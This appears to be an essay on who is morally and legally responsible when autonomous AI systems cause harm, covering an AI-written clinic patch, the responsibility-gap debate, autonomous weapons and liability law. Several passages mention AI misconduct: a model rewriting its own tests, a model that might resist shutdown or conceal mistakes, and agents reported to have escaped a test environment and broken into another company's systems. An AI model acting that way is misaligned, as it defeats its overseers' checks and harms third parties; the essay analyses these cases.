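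Suppose a company runs appointment software for clinics. Its head of security signs a policy that lets an AI model write and release security patches without approval. Each patch must pass a fixed set of tests and go to 1% of the servers first, and the servers must be able to return to the old version automatically. At 3 a.m. the model patches a flaw in how the software handles uploaded files, and the patch deletes some patients' documents. The servers return to the old version within minutes, but this does not restore the documents.

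Nobody had time to refuse that patch at 3 a.m., so no human decided to deploy it. The head of security may have made a decision earlier, when she signed the policy. If she had the authority to reject the policy, spent two weeks considering it, and knew that it covered file handling and that 300 trial patches had caused no harm, then she was able to refuse and chose to let patches of this kind go out unread. It is then reasonable to ask her why nobody checked whether returning to the old version would also restore lost data.

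Who is responsible can change if the model starts releasing many more patches under the same policy. By the 3/n rule, 300 patches without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. At 10 patches a month, that allows for up to one harmful patch every 10 months. If the model later releases 2,000 a month, it allows for up to 20 every month. The person who approved the policy never accepted that risk, unless she knew about the increase and left the policy in place. A standing policy therefore needs a limit on volume or a date by which someone must renew it.

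She would also lack the necessary information if the model had begun to rewrite the tests, because "passes the tests" would no longer mean what it meant when she signed. If the policy excluded file handling and the software misclassified the patch, she had refused permission for this kind of change. The company would have to find out who had approved the classifier and whether that person knew how often it was wrong.

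The Pentagon's instruction and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would treat this policy differently. The paper allows automatic patches if there are fixed tests, a limited first release, automatic reversal and a check that doesn't depend on the model that wrote the patch. The instruction requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions, and a general policy signed months earlier probably wouldn't count as approval. Human review would give someone a chance to spot the deletion, if they had time to look, but it would also leave the flaw open until a reviewer was available. That is a serious drawback if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

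## Whether earlier decisions make someone morally responsible for the later act

It is fair to ask the head of security in the clinic example to explain the policy she signed. It is harder to say whether she also deserves blame for the documents the model's patch deleted. Philosophers have been arguing about cases like hers for more than twenty years.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from an ordinary rule about machines. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down their house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. An operating manual, written or implicit, lets users know what a machine will do, and so transfers control of it to them.

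Machines that keep learning in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The general argument has four steps:

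1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can neither control nor foresee its particular acts.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Some of its acts therefore cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

The conclusion follows if the other three claims are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find a fault in one of them.

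### How much someone has to foresee

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the example of a drunk driver to explain how responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A driver who hits a cyclist may be too drunk at that moment to control the car, but people still blame the driver for choosing to drink while knowing that they would drive. The paper also mentions that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result, even though they couldn't predict it.

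Matthias partly accepts this. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats that as a separate point. In another footnote he argues that statistical foresight doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors.

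A company can be almost certain that its system will hurt someone without knowing who or when. Suppose tests show that its delivery robot knocks over and injures someone about once in 100,000 trips, and the company plans a million trips a year. It should expect about 10 injuries a year. If the injuries happen independently, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000.

That knowledge alone does not make the robot company blameworthy. IDx knew that its software, IDx-DR, would miss some cases of eye disease, but using it may still be better than leaving people unexamined. The robot company deserves blame if the risk was unreasonable, for instance if a lower speed would have prevented most of the injuries at little cost. It also needs a better justification than IDx did, because the pedestrians it endangers may get nothing from the deliveries.

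Suppose two companies release identical robots on the same evidence, and one robot breaks a child's leg while the other never hurts anyone. If people deserve blame only for their decisions, the two companies deserve the same amount. Yet many people would blame the first company more, just as they blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. Philosophers have disagreed about whether luck should matter in this way since long before learning machines existed. On either view, a company that takes an unreasonable risk of a foreseeable kind of harm can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee the particular accident.

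### Harm that nobody could have expected

A careful company might still release a system that causes harm in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. The release would then be a cause of the harm, but nobody would be to blame. The same is true of many accidents that don't involve learning machines. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. He thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost.

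Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, doubt that the responsibility gap exists or that it matters. One reason is that people can investigate an accident, compensate the victims and repair the system without finding anyone to blame. But the gap would matter more if blameless accidents became common, or if companies could escape blame by choosing systems they don't understand.

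Matthias argues that people can't avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs can't do jobs such as medical diagnosis or traffic control. That may be true of some jobs, but the lift company could sell a system with fixed rules if it accepted longer average waits. If it chooses a much less predictable system for a small gain, others can reasonably criticise that choice, whatever the lift does later.

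### Whether the machine could take the blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers the designers, the commander who ordered the aircraft's use and the machine itself, and concludes that blaming any of them would be unsatisfactory.

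There are good reasons not to blame the machine. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a more practical reason. People with authority know they could lose their job or their freedom for misusing it, and this can influence them before they act. Engineers can retrain an AI model or switch it off, but it has no career to lose. Developers could try to make threats deter a model by giving it a strong interest in its own survival, but it might then resist shutdown or conceal its mistakes.

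It is less clear that the designers and the commander should escape blame. Sparrow argues that when an agent acts autonomously, for ends that it has in some sense chosen, nobody else is responsible for what it does. But such a machine would itself seem to be a candidate for blame. If it isn't one because its "reasons" are only the results of its programming and training, it is hard to see why it should relieve the people who programmed and used it of responsibility. Sparrow answers that advanced machines are likely to fall between these two cases. Even so, a partly independent machine would more plausibly reduce those people's responsibility than remove it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal, also rejects his argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

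Sparrow excludes "fire and forget" weapons from the argument, although people call them autonomous. He thinks these weapons, which have only a limited ability to steer themselves or pursue a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise.

Today's AI agents are more independent than such weapons, but people still shape what they do. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the agents to pursue advanced hacking, made them less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Given those instructions, OpenAI could foresee that the agents would try to break into computers. How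 much blame its staff deserve therefore depends largely on how good their reasons were for trusting the containment.

### Responsibility through command

Sparrow thinks the gap is especially serious in war, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death. He regards this as the minimum respect that people owe their enemies. Relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, and without a responsible person nobody can prosecute a war crime. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify anyone responsible.

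Himmelreich (2019) replies that this kind of argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. He also begins to defend the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks for the answer in the military chain of command. This approach has some merit, since officers can't predict everything their soldiers will do either, but they decide whether to send them, with what orders and after how much training.

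The comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers is limited because a machine cannot share blame with its commander, while a soldier who murders a prisoner is guilty even if an officer is also to blame. Commanders can prevent a weapon from doing any harm by not using it, but that control is not enough to justify blaming them if they had no way to find out what the weapon was likely to do.

### Control without a person in the loop

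Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that many people use without defining. They adapt an idea from the philosophy of free will that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

They call one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If children walked into a target area and this gave the commander a reason to stop, the system would have to detect them and change what it did. It must also do this reliably across different situations. Their example is software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background of the photographs. It gave the right answer on most pictures but would have called a husky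 in the snow a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it can't tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. They don't feel responsible for how it is used, because they assume commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept the responsibility, but they were poorly trained and believe the weapon can tell the difference. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, but no one involved both knows its limits and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap in such a case. Better training could close it before anyone was hurt.

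Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A system can respond to reasons that people built into it beforehand, and the person who understands it may have done their part months earlier. Engineers can also help by changing the surroundings. For example, a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has very little control, despite being in the loop.

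A system can also be under meaningful human control and do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has such control, which is why the commander is to blame. The account also doesn't settle which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them. Waymo's cars were responding to a human reason when they made way for school buses, but a different reason should have taken priority.

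Tracing is demanding in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can properly assess all this just because official procedures require it.

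### An informed decision to use force

The weapons debate is mainly about how much of this judgement a person can exercise in advance. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks an informed human decision before the use of force is enough. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) suggests no longer describing people as "in" or "on" the loop, because this implies continuous supervision that even conventional weapons don't have.

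One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats approach than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them by itself. Horowitz finds human judgement both in the commander's decision to authorise the gun and in the operator's decision to switch modes.

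Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile for places where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares this to existing radar-guided missiles and says the main difference is a smarter seeker. In a harder case, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft to find and shoot down enemy bombers. He thinks this commander, too, would be responsible for the use of force.

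Opponents want a human to make a decision closer to the attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the philosopher Peter Asaro insists that an operator must decide to initiate each attack shortly before it happens. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross also want people to keep control over the use of force. The main objection to Horowitz's view is that someone can give a general authorisation without judging any particular person. For example, a commander might authorise a drone to attack armed men in a village over the next six hours. In the fifth hour, the drone finds a man holding his rifle above his head to surrender. Nobody has decided whether to attack this man, because the commander's decision was only about armed men in general. Sparrow similarly objects to anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

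Many accepted weapons also kill people whom nobody has individually judged; an artillery crew may never see the people it shells. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that using autonomous weapons shows enemy combatants the same respect as using widely accepted ones. This is a good answer to the claim that every killing requires a personal judgement. It is weaker in the case of the surrendering man, because the artillery crew at least chose a place and a time, while the drone's commander left much of both undecided.

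An advance decision can therefore be more or less specific. Four things make a difference, as a comparison of Horowitz's two main examples with the imaginary drone shows:

| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Missile that selects its target after launch | Drone in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Enemy aircraft | People who appear to be armed |
| Area | Close to the ship | Airspace within the missile's reach | The whole village |
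| Duration | Until the operator switches it off | One flight | Six hours |
| Predictability | High if no other aircraft are near | Depends on whether civilian or friendly aircraft are near | Low, because people move, hide and surrender |

Area and duration matter partly because they affect how many people the weapon will encounter. If the drone mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter and encounters 20 civilians on a short mission along an empty road, it will attack a civilian by mistake about once in 50 missions. If it encounters 500 during six hours in the village, it will average one mistaken attack every two missions. A commander who sends it to the village therefore accepts 25 times the risk of the road mission, even with the same software. Sparrow describes a US Air Force project for a weapon that would search a large area, 33 square miles, for targets such as missile launchers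 and armoured vehicles.

Horowitz's argument is therefore strong for the Phalanx and much weaker for the drone. The missile falls between them, depending on what other aircraft are in the area. He might well agree, since he expects autonomous weapons to work best in a "cleaner" environment and thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight. But he also uses the word "informed", and an authorisation doesn't show that the person who gave it understood the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this objection to an earlier argument that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough to keep an autonomous weapon under control.

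In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how hard the judgement can be for a person on the spot. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

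Ramos thinks AI might have noticed contradictions in the reports. But he wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road might be playing or planting a bomb. Like Horowitz, he thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. They differ mainly on whether AI could ever reduce the need for oversight on the ground. Horowitz allows that much better AI could, whereas Ramos thinks no amount of data or computing power will replace human judgement there. His own mistake shows that a person's approval doesn't guarantee a correct decision, though in his case it meant someone could explain the decision afterwards.

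### Many hands

Even a well-informed commander relies on designers, testers and maintenance crews. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be difficult to blame any of them for much of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed this "problem of many hands" in 1980.

Suppose 20 teams work on a system, and each accepts a 1% chance that its part will cause a serious failure. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a serious failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Each team may be able to justify its 1% even though nobody has considered whether 18% is acceptable.

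Porter and colleagues replace the question "who is responsible?" with narrower statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, though an AI system can be responsible only in the sense of causing the occurrence or having a task. The occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence. They draw a diagram that starts from one bad outcome and add its causes, followed by the duties that came with each actor's role. They then ask who meets the conditions for legal liability and moral responsibility.

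Their example is an imaginary cargo ship that an operator controls from the shore. The operator sees that it will hit another ship, but the connection fails before they can change course. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Rain and a build-up of salt on its poorly maintained cameras prevent the software from recognising the other ship in time, and several of that ship's crew die in the collision. The moral part of the analysis looks roughly like this:

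| Actor | Occurrence | Is the actor morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Did not change course | No, because the connection had failed |
| Remote operator | Did not warn the other crew | Possibly, if the operator could have raised an alarm |
| Ship's owner | Did not maintain the cameras | Probably, because the danger was foreseeable, if better maintenance was possible |
| Manufacturer | Decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to use | Depends on whether it could foresee such a serious failure |

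The operator's two omissions have different answers. Separating them makes it harder to treat the operator as a moral crumple zone for the whole accident, but it doesn't excuse a failure to raise the alarm. Porter and colleagues also suggest naming the institution at first if nobody yet knows which of its staff made a decision. Investigators should still try to find out, because naming only "the manufacturer" can become a way of avoiding the question of who decided.

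The diagram does not show how much blame each actor deserves, and someone who contributed little can deserve a lot. A technician who knowingly signs off failing cameras may be more to blame than an engineer who carefully wrote half the software. But the diagram can show that a role is missing. If none of the 20 teams had the job of adding up the risks, the managers who divided the work should have to explain why they did not assign it.

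## How the law assigns liability among the parties

Even a careful analysis can find that several parties contributed to a harm without settling who must compensate the injured person. A court, a regulator or an insurer then has to decide who pays. Lawyers mostly rely on negligence, strict product liability and regulatory duties, and a different party may be liable under each for the same accident.

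### Negligence, defects and licences

Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist because its front camera is dirty. In a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. If the operator's staff skipped the daily cleaning, the operator is the natural defendant.

Under strict product liability, the cyclist has to show only that the shuttle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. The cyclist could sue the manufacturer, arguing that a safe shuttle would detect a dirty camera and stop.

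A regulatory duty comes from a statute or a licence. If the operator's licence requires daily inspections, the regulator can fine the operator for missing one even if the shuttle never hits anyone. The SEC could likewise act against Knight Capital because the firm had broken the rule on trading controls long before it lost money. But a fine usually goes to the state, so the cyclist still needs one of the other two claims.

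Negligence law doesn't demand every possible precaution. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving one out is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a car at dusk costs $200,000 and would reduce the chance of a $10 million injury by 5 percentage points. The tests are worth $500,000, so it is careless to skip them. Courts use the formula as a guide and seldom calculate it, partly because nobody knows P precisely.

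US courts often bring this weighing back when they define a defect, even though strict liability should make it unnecessary. Florida's courts use two tests, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). Under the first, courts compare the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A robotaxi's braking threshold could be a defect under the second test if a lower one would have prevented serious collisions while causing only a few needless stops.

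The United States has no federal liability law for driverless cars, so these state rules apply. According to National Law Review, the manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or the remote operator could each be at fault. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, but complying would not protect them from lawsuits. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) advises companies to examine their original code, their testing and their decisions about updates, because any of these could lead to a claim.

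### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known US verdict on automated driving concerns a crash in which a human was driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

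Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road, and Tesla blamed McGee. The judge let the main design claims go to a jury anyway, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes. The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three things:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

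In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million. Reuters (2025) reported that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to about $243 million.

The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that carmakers did not commonly offer these features in 2019, that McGee was overriding the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false stops. The increase in false stops is a real trade-off. What carmakers offered in 2019 is also relevant, because Florida law judges a design by what was possible when the company made the car, but an industry can be slow to adopt a feasible feature. Restricting Autopilot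 to suitable roads would have caused no false stops, although drivers would have lost the use of it elsewhere.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Florida's attorney general has asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, or about $128 million. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside.

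The case is weak evidence of what a jury would decide about a driverless car, because this jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to a distracted driver. It does show that a supervising driver doesn't necessarily protect the company from liability for its design. Without a driver, a jury would have to divide that 67% among the companies involved, unless the injured person or someone else on the road was also at fault.

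### Naming someone before the accident

Some countries identify a responsible party in advance. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every car that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, and will be listed in a public register.

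The test is whether the car can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government applies it to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass for a city centre by day but not at night. The safety standard must aim to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than Waymo's comparison with all human drivers, including drunk ones.

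If nobody in the car can take over, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey. The operator would generally be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat of a self-driving car would generally commit no offence through the way the car drives while the system is engaged. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes exceptions, including using the car in a dangerous state.

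The government could suspend an authorisation after a single traffic offence by the car, or while it investigates a suspected one. It could also require companies to nominate an individual responsible for the information they provide. Withholding or falsifying safety information would be an offence, which would cover conduct like Cruise's incomplete crash report.

No part of this authorisation and licensing scheme was in force in June 2026. Carrilho wrote for Net Zero Compare in September that the government was aiming for 2027. A separate British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't first have to identify the faulty design choice or update. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

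Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres the car proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The keeper, the person or company that runs the car, must maintain it and make sure someone does the supervisor's job.

The supervisor could easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. German compensation law reduces that risk by making the car's keeper liable for injuries from its operation even without fault, except in cases of force majeure. This strict liability is capped at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries involving autonomous driving. A victim with larger losses needs another claim, such as negligence.

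Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also provide an emergency hotline and a way for police to talk to a remote operator, and be able to direct cars out of an area within two minutes of an emergency request. The state's DMV considers the notices when deciding on permits, National Law Review reports. The notices give companies a reason to fix recurring faults but don't compensate anyone a car has hit.

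California's notice identifies who must deal with a violation, while the German keeper's liability and the British insurer's duty to pay determine who compensates the victim. A pedestrian with hospital bills benefits most from the compensation rules. None of these rules establishes which engineer or manager made the mistake, so someone still has to investigate.

### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

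The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to two main parties when an AI system is "high-risk", a category that includes software for prioritising emergency patients and for selecting job applicants. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system for professional purposes.

The provider has to manage risks, test the system, document it, enable it to keep logs and monitor it after release. The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider. Regulators can fine either party up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing in most of these duties.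 (Smaller companies pay the lower amount.)

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise the danger of trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

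The oversight required by the Act has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and there is no general requirement for a person to approve each output. A provider might therefore argue that strict limits and a stop button are enough for a very fast system. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a decision, but regulators could still ask whether oversight was effective if a nurse had the authority to override a triage program but never had time to do so.

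Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A hospital that retrains a triage program on its own records might therefore become its provider, even if its staff think they have only adjusted the settings.

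Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act's detailed high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

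The EU AI Act mainly imposes regulatory duties rather than giving victims a way to claim compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025. A victim therefore has to use national law or the EU's new product liability rules.

### Software as a product

Those rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that they apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

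The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car, on a phone or on a company's servers. It also covers manufacturers that build a product for their own use, so a robotaxi company can be liable for a car it built but never sold. Free software that people develop outside any commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

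A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, and the preamble mentions users who lose concentration while operating a machine. Warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe. A European court hearing a case like Benavides would therefore have to consider whether Tesla should have expected drivers to look away.

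Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product left their control. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use this defence when the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that can still send updates to a car has this control. But an owner who negligently fails to install an update and is then injured may receive less compensation.

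A company that substantially modifies a car outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service, as a taxi company might, is liable as if it had made the car. It can defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part its modification didn't affect. If a defective component causes the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either the car's manufacturer or the component's, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

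A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim either. In Benavides, Tesla owes only 33% of the $129 million in compensation. In a similar case under the directive, a liable manufacturer would owe the victims all their covered losses and would have to seek the driver's share from him.

The preamble also addresses machines that learn in use, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This removes much of the practical problem in Matthias's example of the lift that adjusted its own settings, because an injured passenger would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular behaviour.

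But his executive would still get nothing, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. The executive lost money by missing a meeting. The directive also would not compensate the clinics whose working files an AI-written patch deleted, or investors who lost money because of a trading program.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. It is not enough that they did not know about the defect. When the defence succeeds, the victim is left with the loss. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest.

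### Getting the evidence

A victim can't easily prove that software was defective when the company holds the code, test results and logs. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla repeatedly denied having certain crash data in Benavides, and that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who found it. The judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. A family with less money or a less persistent lawyer might not have obtained that data, and might have lost the case without it.

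Under the EU directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, for instance by lacking a legally required log.

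Even full disclosure may not help a claimant who can't interpret a neural network. If proving the defect would be excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that the product was probably defective, and the court then presumes that it was. A similar rule applies to causation. The company can rebut either presumption.

Companies object that such rules could make them pay for accidents their products did not cause. That could happen if a driverless car's records were ambiguous. It is still reasonable for the company to bear more of the uncertainty, because it decides what the car records and is usually the only party that can improve those records.

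### A collision at dusk

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian at dusk. One company designed and tested the driving system and supplies its updates, while another runs the taxis. The table shows who would probably be liable for each of four possible mistakes, assuming the British scheme is in force and the new EU rules apply to the car.

| Mistake | Britain | EU | United States | Deciding evidence |
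|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Braking threshold badly set | Self-driving entity | Manufacturer, for a defective product | Manufacturer, for a design defect | The car's estimate, the threshold and whether a lower one was practical |
| (b) Dusk never tested | Self-driving entity | Manufacturer, if the car was less safe at dusk than people may expect | Manufacturer, for a design defect, negligent testing or a missing warning | Test records and new tests at dusk |
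| (c) Operator extended the hours | Licensed operator, and perhaps the self-driving entity if it allowed the change | Operator under national law, or as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the car | Operator, for negligence, and perhaps the manufacturer if it gave no warning | Approved hours, instructions and a record of who changed the limit |
| (d) Update degraded detection | Self-driving entity | Manufacturer, which can't argue that the defect arose after sale | Manufacturer, for the new version's design or negligent testing | Both versions run on the recorded approach |

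The British column shows who answers to the regulator. In Britain, the pedestrian would claim from the insurer in all four cases, and the insurer could then claim from the party at fault. In Germany, the pedestrian could claim from the keeper, normally the taxi company, whichever mistake caused the collision. In the United States, the pedestrian would have more to prove and would probably sue both companies.

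Suppose the car's log shows that the software put the probability of a person ahead at 3% when the car still had time to stop. The software brakes only at 5% or above, so the car drove on. Engineers run the previous version on the same recording and get 40%, so the update probably caused the failure to brake. The manufacturer could reply that, under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. That would be a weak defence here, since the new version didn't brake for a pedestrian whom the old one would have braked for.

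If both versions give 3%, the next question is whether the 5% threshold for braking was reasonable. A car that braked at 2% would have stopped, but it would also make more needless stops. The manufacturer's records of how it weighed that trade-off would help to show whether 5% was a reasonable choice. A company that never considered another threshold would find 5% harder to defend.

The missing tests are different because failing to test is not in itself a defect. If new tests show that the car detects people equally well by day and at dusk, the omission made no difference, and the pedestrian needs another explanation for the accident. If detection is much worse at dusk, earlier tests would probably have revealed this, and the manufacturer could have kept the taxis off the road then.

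Whether the operator was at fault depends on what it knew and was allowed to do. If the manufacturer had approved service only until 6 p.m. and the collision happened at 6:20, the operator is in a weak position. Its position would be much better if the manufacturer's software offered "extended hours" as an ordinary setting, with no warning. If both companies contributed to the collision, as when an operator extends the hours into a period that the manufacturer never tested, a court could hold both liable. The pedestrian's own carelessness, such as stepping out suddenly, might reduce what either company owes.

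### If nobody can prove which stage failed

The evidence may be less clear than in this example. Suppose the log is damaged, and the court puts the probability of having caused the injury at 30% for the threshold, 25% for the missing tests, 20% for the extended hours and 25% for the update. Assume for simplicity that exactly one of these was the cause. In an ordinary negligence claim, the pedestrian has to show that a particular defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the injury.

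If a different company had handled each of the four stages, none would reach a 50% probability of having caused the injury. The pedestrian would lose against each, even though the court was certain that one of them had caused it. If one manufacturer had handled the design, tests and update, its probability would be 80%, and the pedestrian could win against it without knowing which of its three mistakes caused the injury.

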